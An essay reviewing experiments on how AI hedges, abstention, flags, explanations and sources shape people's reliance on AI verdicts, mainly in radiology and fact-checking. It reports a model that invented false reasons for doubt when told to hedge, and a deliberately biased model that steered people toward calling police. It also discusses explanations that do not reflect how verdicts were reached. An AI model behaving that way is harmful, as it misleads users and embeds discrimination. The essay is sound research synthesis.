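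Readers also seem to react very strongly to particular phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on trivia answers 4% of the time when they opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The figures for individual phrases are imprecise. All are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, and "I'm pretty sure it's" scored 52% while "I'm pretty certain it's" scored 80%. But the gap between the extremes is too large to be chance. Chat models expressed doubt most often with "I'm not sure", so their usual hedge may lead people to dismiss an answer that they would have checked if the phrase had been milder.

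Steyvers and colleagues next estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied an answer to which the model gave a low probability. People's estimates in this subset were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better than estimates based on ordinary explanations. This was a simulation, because no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People using such a system might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

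On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their estimates but did not make these answers more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those same cases. Matched hedges helped participants notice doubtful answers, but participants did not know enough to correct them.

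Instructing a model to hedge can also introduce errors. When Steyvers and colleagues told a model to say it was unsure in its explanations, it made up reasons for doubt. In one question, two carts collided and stuck together, and the model had correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. Its unsure version added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Developers who adjust a system's tone this way could give users a false reason to reject a correct verdict.

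### Why hedging helped in some studies and not in others

In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did not help people tell right choices from wrong ones. This seems to conflict with the medical experiment, where even random hedges helped. The table compares the same kinds of answers with and without a hedge.

| Hedge | Which answers carried it | Right answers followed, without → with hedge | Wrong answers followed, without → with hedge |
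|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first person | Random half | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% |
| Kim and colleagues, impersonal | Random half | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% |
| Poelitz and colleagues, known errors | Wrong answers only | None hedged | 59% → 34% |
| Poelitz and colleagues, model's uncertainty | 29 wrong, 13 right | 87% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

In the last row, hedging reduced acceptance of right choices more than of wrong ones, but both figures are based on few messages, and Poelitz and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on acceptance of either kind. The researchers used the model's uncertainty to decide which messages to hedge, which worked little better than choosing at random. Of the hedged messages, 69% were about wrong choices, compared with about 64% of all choices in the experiment.

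Poelitz and colleagues also found that the models reported more uncertainty when instructions were vague. When the researchers added puzzle pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the reported uncertainty barely changed. The models often assigned high confidence to a look-alike instead of dividing their confidence among the candidates. A hedge based on reported uncertainty will therefore often be missing when two possibilities are easy to confuse.

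Random hedges did less damage in the medical experiment than in the puzzle experiment, probably because people could check the answers. They could search the internet, and anyone who rejected a wrong "yes" automatically had the right answer. Participants in the puzzle experiment could only compare the AI's description with the instruction. They could accept the choice, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction. When the AI's choice was right, any response except acceptance counted as a mistake, even a request for an explanation, which in real use might only have taken some time. The medical experiment counted only the final answer.

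Hedging some verdicts may also affect how people treat the others. In the puzzle experiment, acceptance of wrong choices that the system failed to hedge rose from 56% to 62%. The rise was too small to be conclusive, but people may assume that an unhedged verdict is safe, much as referrers may assume that a report without an alert contains nothing important. In the medical experiment, however, people followed unhedged wrong answers no more often when other answers carried hedges than when none did.

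Kim and colleagues reported a significant gain in accuracy from first-person hedges in the medical experiment, although Poelitz and colleagues cite it as evidence that hedging lowers acceptance without improving accuracy. The two experiments suggest that a hedge can make people more selective about which verdicts they follow if it appears mainly on wrong verdicts or if people can check the verdicts. Otherwise, it may only make people follow all verdicts less, whether right or wrong.

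### Words and percentages

A percentage is less vague than "fairly sure", but users may not know what it is a percentage of. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 who used AI chatbots at least weekly. Some took a confidence of 85% to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

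These readings would lead people to check different things. Someone who thinks 15% of an answer is false will look for the false part, while someone who thinks the whole answer has a 15% chance of being false should look for evidence about its conclusion. A medical label such as "82% chance that this nodule is cancer" would at least make clear what the number refers to.

The interviewees also used the AI's confidence to decide how much checking to do. One said it indicated "how much research I should put in myself". Another assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer and that they didn't need to check it. Checking less when the AI is confident makes its confident errors particularly hard to catch, though it would be a reasonable way to save effort with a well-calibrated system.

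Warren and colleagues then compared the formats in an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Each answer came with a percentage, a confidence label, information about sources, sources combined with wording that conveyed confidence, or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator.

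This experiment measured opinions of the chatbot, so it cannot show whether words or percentages help people reject wrong verdicts. The fact that the effects faded may also be less relevant to professional decisions, because a doctor may wait months to learn whether a verdict was right, or never find out.

### Systems that sometimes give no advice

An AI system can also express doubt by abstaining. Whether that helps depends partly on how well the person would decide alone. Suppose a system would get 80 of 100 cases right if it answered them all, but it abstains on the 20 it is least certain about, of which it would have got 10 right. Of its 80 remaining verdicts, 70 are right. A person who follows all of them and gets 12 of the other 20 cases right will make 82 right decisions, two more than by always following the AI. If the person gets only 8 of those 20 right, the total falls to 78.

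This calculation assumes that people treat the remaining 80 verdicts as they did before. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. For the other group, the AI answered "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers told this group that the system gave advice when it judged its input to be useful, although they picked the two decisions at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

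The effect of abstention depended on how skilled people thought they were. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, abstention raised acceptance of the later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so the difference seems to come from how skilled they believed they were rather than from their ability.

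Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from becoming less willing to accept the AI's advice. When their first choice was wrong, both groups accepted advice at similar rates (about 57 to 61%) before the first abstention or the equivalent point with constant advice. Afterwards, acceptance was 67% with abstention and 41% with constant advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since self-rated experts found the task about a fifth less demanding when the AI sometimes gave no advice. By their own estimate, however, lower effort explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Experts in the constant-advice group may also have become annoyed, because on the two decisions where the other group got no advice, the AI always recommended a good option they had not chosen, even if their own choice was equally good. The researchers found no signs of annoyance, but they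 checked after the fact and in a small group.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the experiment can show only whether abstention reduces underreliance. The self-rated experts also made more accurate final decisions with abstention, but accepting more advice could hardly lower their accuracy when none of it was wrong. It remains unknown whether they would also have followed wrong advice more often.

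People can also abstain, as when a doctor orders another test instead of settling on a diagnosis. Five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) suggest that people do this less often when an AI answer is available. The 3,132 participants each answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model nearly always got wrong. In the last experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically, and in the others people could request it. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

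| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment without money at stake, AI advice lowered the share of right answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Putting money at stake made people consult the AI somewhat less and answer more accurately when the AI was available, but it did not bring "I don't know" answers back to their earlier level.

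Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong. Stronger models often got most of them right, and people with an accurate AI could sensibly decline to answer less often. The experiments therefore do not show how often AI advice misleads people in practice. They also did not vary how firmly the AI answered or allow it to abstain. They do show that people who find a question too hard may not infer that it is too hard for the AI as well. If that also holds in professional work, an AI system that always answers could lead doctors to settle cases they would otherwise have left open for another test.

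### Recommendations and flags

The experiments described so far varied how sure the AI sounded. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) varied whether the AI told people what to do. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to either send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

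The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants decided without AI. The other four groups saw output from a language model, and for two of them the model was biased. The biased model was much more likely to suggest involving the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. The researchers created this bias by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on only 2,000 short sentences.

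The output also came in two forms. The directive form was a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The descriptive form was a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The flag appeared when the directive form would have recommended police help, and no flag appeared when it would have recommended medical help.

Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If someone would call the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.8 would raise that to about 55%, and one of 1.5 to about 39%. The table shows how much model output that favoured calling the police increased the odds that participants called them.

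| Output | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) |

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the men differently by race or religion. When the biased model gave recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for men described as Muslim as for other men. Among non-experts the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical training gave little protection. When the same model gave flags instead, neither group's decisions differed significantly by race or religion.

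Adam and colleagues explain that the flag left participants enough leeway to use their own judgement. The structure of the task may explain this, since a recommendation to call the police answers the question participants have to decide, and they can accept it without further thought. A flag is only a claim about violence, which participants still have to compare with the call summary and the instruction about when to involve the police. If the summary describes a frightened man who has threatened no one, they have a reason to discount the flag.

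Directive wording may explain only part of the difference. "Risk of violence" is also a weaker claim than "you should call for police help", and participants who saw flags received no message when the model favoured medical help.

The results do not clearly show that flags made people more selective. Even the unbiased model's flags had no reliable effect on non-experts, who seem to have largely ignored the AI and so avoided its bias but also missed any help it could give. Clinicians came closer to selective reliance, since they responded to flags from the unbiased model and not to those from the biased one, but the ranges of uncertainty around those two figures overlap. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have flagged too many calls for clinicians to take its flags seriously. Because the calls had no established right answers, the experiment measured equal treatment, not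 accuracy.

The finding of equal treatment is less certain for clinicians than it appears. When clinicians saw flags from the biased model, their odds ratio for African-American men was 1.12, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.76 to 1.65, a range that includes the 1.54 found with recommendations. Stating a man's race explicitly may also have put participants on their guard, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that indicating race through a name or an accent might have revealed biases that this method missed.

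### Firm advice for novices

If a flag does nothing for non-experts, they may need firmer advice than experts do. Francisco Maria Calisto has studied this idea in breast imaging. Calisto's blog post *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis* (2023) describes research on AI systems that adapt their tone and explanations to a clinician's experience. According to the vendor Simbo AI's summary of results from Calisto's team, possibly from a later study, interns and junior clinicians made 39.2% fewer errors with a more confident AI agent, and more senior clinicians made 5.5% fewer with a more suggestive one. Both groups also reached a diagnosis faster.

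These second-hand figures do not show that novices need a firm tone. They compare the adapted versions with ordinary AI output, and the adapted versions changed the explanations as well as the tone. Novices also usually make more errors to begin with, so they have more room to improve. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would have to show both versions to both groups. Simbo AI's summary also does not separate right verdicts from wrong ones, though a firm tone could help when the verdict is right and do harm when it is wrong.

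The other experiments suggest that this risk is real. Non-experts in the crisis-call experiment followed the biased model's recommendations at least as readily as clinicians did. In the finance experiment, people who did not rate themselves as experts already accepted about 70% of the advice, so a firmer tone had less underreliance to correct. Firmness may still suit novices in tasks where the AI is much more accurate than they are and they tend to ignore it, but in tasks where the AI is often wrong, novices are the least likely to notice.

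## Experiments on the reasons the AI gives

Unlike a firm tone, the reasons an AI gives might help readers notice that a verdict is wrong, because readers can compare them with the patient, the image or an outside source. But reasons can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. Researchers have tested both possibilities by pairing AI verdicts with different explanations, and their results seem at first to conflict.

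### Three formats of AI advice for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a collection of teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A case consisted of a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from options. One group of 24 worked without AI. The others also read text about each case by GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer systems have long overtaken, in one of three formats:

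- A plain diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists, about 63 words per case).
- A list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification (30 radiologists, about 209 words).
- A step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis (23 radiologists, about 189 words).

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many tumours in the liver, and the correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. The plain text suggested a cancer that had spread, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The step-by-step text named melanoma and then went through the symptoms, the scans and the history. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first, followed by four other diseases, and never mentioned melanoma.

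| | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first item) | 80% |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step gain was statistically significant. The ranges appear because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct from cases where it contained errors. Participants counted as following the list if they gave its first item as the diagnosis.

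Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge whether to follow the AI or override it. The figures fit this conclusion well when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the plain diagnosis.

### Whether the steps helped radiologists catch errors

GPT-4 was wrong in five cases when it gave a plain diagnosis and in four when it explained step by step. Radiologists followed the wrong advice in 34 of 120 answers (28%) with the plain diagnosis and 28 of 92 (30%) with the steps, as calculated from the group sizes and published percentages. The step-by-step explanations therefore did not make radiologists more likely to override a wrong diagnosis.

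By the same arithmetic, when GPT-4's advice was right, radiologists followed it in 320 of 360 answers (89%) with the plain diagnosis and 340 of 368 (92%) with the steps. These correct answers make up 66.7% of all the plain group's answers and 73.9% of the step-by-step group's. This 7.2-point difference is the step-by-step group's entire reported advantage. More than half of it came from GPT-4 being right in one more case out of 20 when it wrote out steps, and the rest came from radiologists following right advice slightly more often.

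Cases with wrong advice added about the same number of points in both groups, although the step-by-step group had one fewer of them. That group may therefore have been slightly better at finding the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, but four or five cases, each about a different patient, are too few to tell.

When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists' odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with steps as with a plain diagnosis, and 2.8 times as high as with a list. This is the best evidence that the format itself matters. But another adjustment, for the time radiologists took, the length of their answers and the length of the AI's text, cut the gain from steps over no AI from 12.2 points to 4.6, and the gain over the plain diagnosis to 2.5. The step-by-step text was three times as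 long as the plain one, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone makes people trust an answer more. However, checking steps takes time, so adjusting for time may remove part of a real benefit.

They also looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was then 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the steps, so the steps no longer had an advantage over the list. This is weaker evidence against the steps than it looks, because the percentages fit a set of only eight cases, and such high accuracy suggests that GPT-4 was right in all of them. If so, the comparison shows that the three formats work about equally well when the AI is right, but it doesn't test whether any of them helps doctors catch errors.

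The radiologists' response to errors in the steps is more telling. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation contained errors and 90.8% of the time when it was correct. If they had been checking the reasoning, the errors should have made them less likely to follow the advice. Judging by the percentages, half of the 16 correct diagnoses came with a flawed explanation. In the melanoma case, one step was headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the patient description included no laboratory result. Spitzer and colleagues note that the correctness of the explanation made little difference to whether doctors followed the advice.

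GPT-4 alone also did better than any group of radiologists. In a hundred cases like these, the step-by-step group would reject about 6 of GPT-4's 80 right diagnoses and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. Since the group was still right less often than GPT-4, it must have found the correct diagnosis in fewer than about 6 of those 14 cases, so rejecting a wrong diagnosis was evidently easier than finding the right one.

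### Why a list of diagnoses might mislead

Doctors learn to list several possible diagnoses, known as a differential diagnosis, so that they don't settle on one too early. So it is surprising that radiologists followed wrong advice so often when it came as a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that named options seem complete. They cite research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the possible causes of a problem, such as a car that won't start. People tend not to notice when causes are missing from a fault tree, and the tree seems more complete to them when it names more causes. A radiologist who reads five diagnoses for the woman with the painful eye may likewise focus on comparing those five and never think of melanoma.

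This is plausible, but it explains only part of the result. The correct diagnosis was first on the list in 13 cases, second in three and missing in four. An illusion of completeness could do harm in the four cases where the diagnosis was missing, but not in the three where it was second, because there radiologists only had to prefer the second item to the first. Their high rate of agreement with the first item suggests that the ranking also mattered. In the melanoma case, the text labelled the first item "Best Fit" and gave a reason against each of the other four. A reader could find all four reasons sound and still be wrong about the diagnosis.

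Spitzer and colleagues also say that the list named diagnoses without explicit reasoning, but their description of the method and their printed example include a short justification for each diagnosis. A lack of reasons therefore can't explain the list group's results. The experiment didn't include a shorter list, a list in random order, or a list ending in "none of these", any of which would help separate the effect of completeness from the effect of ranking. The list group also received wrong advice about different patients than the other groups did, and some of those wrong diagnoses may have been more tempting.

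### Text that increased overreliance

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the case for written reasons. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, to judge 80 chest X-rays each. For every X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short written explanation, and 20 with both.

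Three experienced radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Their ratings let Kayser and colleagues study combinations that comparing formats alone would miss, such as a wrong suggestion with a largely accurate explanation.

Average accuracy was about the same for all four formats. But when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower with text than with text and a map together, and 6.2 points lower than with a map alone. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text and 63.8% of the time otherwise. When a right suggestion came with a poor explanation, this extra agreement helped, and accuracy was higher with text than with a map. It did the most harm when the suggestion was wrong but the text was mostly correct. Participants were then about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no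 explanation.

A correct explanation can mislead, because a true description of an image often fits several diseases. Suppose the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia and cites a white patch at the base of the right lung. A doctor who looks for the patch will find it. But a partly collapsed lung can produce the same patch, so the doctor has verified the reason without verifying the diagnosis. By Fok and Weld's standard, such an explanation is of little use, because it looks just as good whether the verdict is right or wrong.

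Text and map together worked best when a right suggestion came with a good explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. Accuracy in these cases was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a map alone. A map that highlights the wrong part of the chest is easy to spot, but an error in a fluent sentence about the same X-ray may be harder to notice. Wrong suggestions tend to come with worse explanations, so these pairings will often occur in practice, but a hospital cannot count on them.

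Participants liked the text best and the maps least. They thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Marks on an image can also make people agree with an AI faster without helping them reject wrong advice. In one experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, received simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area or a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with the box and 85.3% with the comparison image. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also accepted both right and wrong advice faster when they saw the box. Every physician saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment cannot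 show how either compares with no explanation.

### Better arguments for wrong diagnoses

If text persuades people whether or not the verdict is right, better-argued text should help when the verdict is right and harm when it is wrong. A study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, found this pattern. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from one of two AI set-ups. OpenAI's GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right in 27%.

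A higher-quality rationale lowered the odds that readers rejected a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and raised the odds that they accepted a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the AI misdiagnosed a usually slow-growing tumour of the lining of the lung as synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer. Its rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers at first missed a dangerous fungal infection. The AI identified it with a rationale that scored five out of five, and all five readers then gave the correct diagnosis.

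Whether better arguments do more good than harm depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose readers normally reject 20% of right suggestions and accept 40% of wrong ones. Applying the two odds ratios changes those figures to about 17% and 53%. If the AI is right in 76 of 100 cases, readers would accept about three more right suggestions and three more wrong ones. If it is right in 27 of 100, they would accept about one more right suggestion and ten more wrong ones. The starting figures are invented, but the comparison shows why a developer should not improve the explanations of an inaccurate system.

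These ratios measure associations, because the researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random. An AI may write its most convincing rationales for wrong diagnoses when the evidence itself is misleading, and readers might have made those mistakes anyway.

Readers with more expertise or more confidence were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratios 0.54 and 0.80, respectively). Expertise may help because a specialist knows which other diseases would produce the same features, and so can recognize when a description is accurate but doesn't settle the diagnosis.

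### Giving readers something to compare

Some researchers have tried to replace persuasive text with material that readers can judge for themselves. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested a display that shows four example images of the disease the AI has named, each with a diagnosis confirmed by doctors. The "two factors" are that the AI must retrieve suitable images and the doctor must recognise the same disease in the patient's X-ray. If the AI says the patient has a collapsed lung, the doctor sees four images of collapsed lungs and can look for the same signs in the patient's X-ray.

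Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each saw 12 chest X-rays, three in each of four formats. They chose from 14 possible diagnoses. The AI was right two-thirds of the time.

| Help given | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four example images | 69% | 27% |

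When the AI was right, doctors were most accurate with the example images, but only five points more accurate than with a diagnosis alone, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely. When the AI was wrong, the images gave no advantage. Solomon and colleagues infer that doctors relied on their own expertise in those cases, because they did about as well as with no AI. But doctors got only about a quarter of those cases right without AI, so the X-rays were probably difficult, and wrong advice could not lower accuracy much. The results would look similar if many doctors had accepted the AI's wrong diagnoses in cases they would otherwise have got wrong in some other way.

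The display may have failed to expose errors because it selects images by the name of the disease. It shows what a typical case looks like, but it adds no information about the patient and does not show what the most likely alternative diagnosis looks like. A doctor comparing a large heart with four other large hearts gets no help in seeing the fluid beside the lung. Showing examples of two competing diagnoses might make a mistake easier to spot, but Solomon and colleagues did not try it.

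### Sources and contradictions

Outside medicine, researchers can give people links to evidence that would settle the question. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then looked at a source, noticed the mistake and corrected it.

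They then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong from memory. One was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an AI system, which was right half the time. The answer could come with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. A correct explanation for the Brazil question gave Brazil's population (213 million), South America's population (440 million) and Brazil's resulting share (about 48%). Participants could open the links but not search the internet themselves.

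Explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow wrong answers less often and right answers more often, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. Only sources, then, made people more selective. Both made people more confident in their own answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question, which is a drawback when the AI is wrong.

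In the experiment, people also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. In the first study, for example, ChatGPT had told one participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each city had hosted them twice. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems could highlight such contradictions for users. However, the contradictions in the experiment occurred naturally, in only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so the effect may partly reflect other features of those three questions. A more capable system may also stop contradicting itself but still make the same error, since a consistent explanation can start from a false premise.

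In the first study, participants checked a source on 30 occasions and still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer on four of them. Sources also help only if people open them, and earlier studies had found that few people click on an AI's links. Links may therefore reassure people just by being there.

### Explaining the verdict or the doubt

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence much easier to reach by placing it in the same window as the verdict. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims of the kind that professional fact-checkers investigate. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage, and participants could open two documents the verdict was based on. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

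One group received no further explanation, a second received reasons for the verdict, and a third received reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt. Warren and colleagues expected the reasons for doubt to reduce overreliance by drawing attention to conflicts in the evidence.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
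| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the doubt | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The three groups did not differ statistically significantly in how often they used the verdicts. They were also about equally selective, using right verdicts roughly 37 to 39 points more often than wrong ones. The explanations did change what people read. Most people without an explanation opened every document, while many with one relied on it and read less of the evidence.

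In this experiment, reading less did no measurable harm, perhaps because the explanations quoted the same documents. It could do harm if an explanation left out an important sentence. People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less, so the people who most need the evidence may be the least likely to look at it.

The explanations of doubt may have failed because they were hard to follow. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false with 31% certainty. Its reasons for the verdict were clear. The claim came from a distorted quotation, and the original had said that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. The explanation of the AI's doubt was harder to follow. It quoted a headline as evidence against the claim and part of the same headline as evidence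 for it. It also noted that "expended to" in a document resembled "invested in building" in the claim, but this similarity gives a reader no information about windmills. Some participants said they used the explanations of doubt to decide when to trust the system less, while others found them contradictory.

The study shows that people will look at evidence when it takes one click within the task. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. Because every group had access to the evidence, the study does not show that access prevented overreliance, although Warren and colleagues lean towards that view. Participants judged the documents partly by their style. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some people treated statistics as a sign of reliability. A developer who adds figures to a verdict may therefore make it look better supported without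 making it easier to check.

### Whether the displayed reason produced the verdict

All these experiments tested how explanations affect people. Whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its verdict is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Jingyi Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how understandable an explanation seems to people, and from utility, which is whether it helps them reach their goal. An explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful.

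There are good reasons to suspect that the explanations in the medical experiments did not show how the AI reached its verdicts. The system that Kayser and colleagues built first chose a finding and then wrote an explanation for it. It learned to write from sentences in real radiology reports, so it could describe typical signs of pneumonia whether or not those signs had led it to that finding. GPT-4's step-by-step text for the melanoma case gave the diagnosis first and the steps afterwards. Since GPT-4 writes a text from beginning to end, the steps it wrote cannot have produced the diagnosis. A model asked to reason before it answers writes the steps first, but its answer may still depend on something they leave out.

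Researchers can look for such a mismatch by changing the input. Suppose an AI rates pneumonia as likely and gives the patient's fever as the reason. A researcher can delete the fever from the description and run the system again. If the AI still rates pneumonia as just as likely, the fever probably mattered less than the explanation implied. Sun describes methods that delete, mask or replace words to estimate which parts of a text influenced a model. Such tests can mislead, because a model may have two reasons that are each sufficient, and removing only one would change nothing. Part of Sun's thesis examines whether existing measures of faithfulness for step-by-step explanations are reliable.

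Faithful explanations may also be harder to read. In the fact-checking experiment, the explanations of the model's uncertainty came from a method that identifies the phrases that affected the model's certainty and builds the text around them. That may be why they included trivial matches between phrases. The reasons for the verdict, which participants found easier to use, came from simply instructing the model to justify its answer with the evidence. If a model relies on superficial matches, a faithful explanation of its reasoning will sound superficial too. This could be useful information about the model, but only to readers who recognise that the superficiality reflects how the model reached its answer.

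How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader is checking. A doctor who reads that a nodule has grown can compare two scans, and growth is evidence of cancer whether or not it influenced the AI. For this kind of check, the reason needs to be true and relevant, but not faithful. Faithfulness matters more when the reader wants to know whether the AI used something it should have ignored. The biased model in the crisis-call experiment responded to race and religion. If it had also written explanations, it could have cited a raised voice or a previous arrest, and a reader who confirmed those details would have learned nothing about the bias.

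A mistake in the AI's explanation is a strong reason to doubt the verdict if the verdict depended on the mistaken step, but the verdict may still be right if the AI wrote that step afterwards. In the radiology experiment, half of the correct step-by-step diagnoses seem to have come with errors in the explanation, so radiologists who rejected every diagnosis with a faulty step would have rejected many correct ones.

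### What could reconcile the results

The two medical experiments on text reached different conclusions, but both are compatible with the idea that written reasons mainly make people agree with the AI more. Kayser and colleagues report that text increased overreliance, while Spitzer and colleagues report that step-by-step text improved accuracy. In the second experiment, radiologists who read the steps followed both right and wrong advice slightly more often than those who read a plain diagnosis. Greater agreement raises accuracy when the AI is usually right, and GPT-4 was right in 80% of those cases.

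Differences in the task probably matter as well. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' experiment only had to say whether the suggested finding was present, so the AI had already framed the question. The radiologists had to type their own diagnosis, which may have prompted them to think of alternatives and could be one reason they so rarely followed wrong plain diagnoses. Explanations increased overreliance when Kim and colleagues asked people to commit to an answer, but had no clear effect when Warren and colleagues gave everyone the evidence and let them choose "do more research" without penalty.

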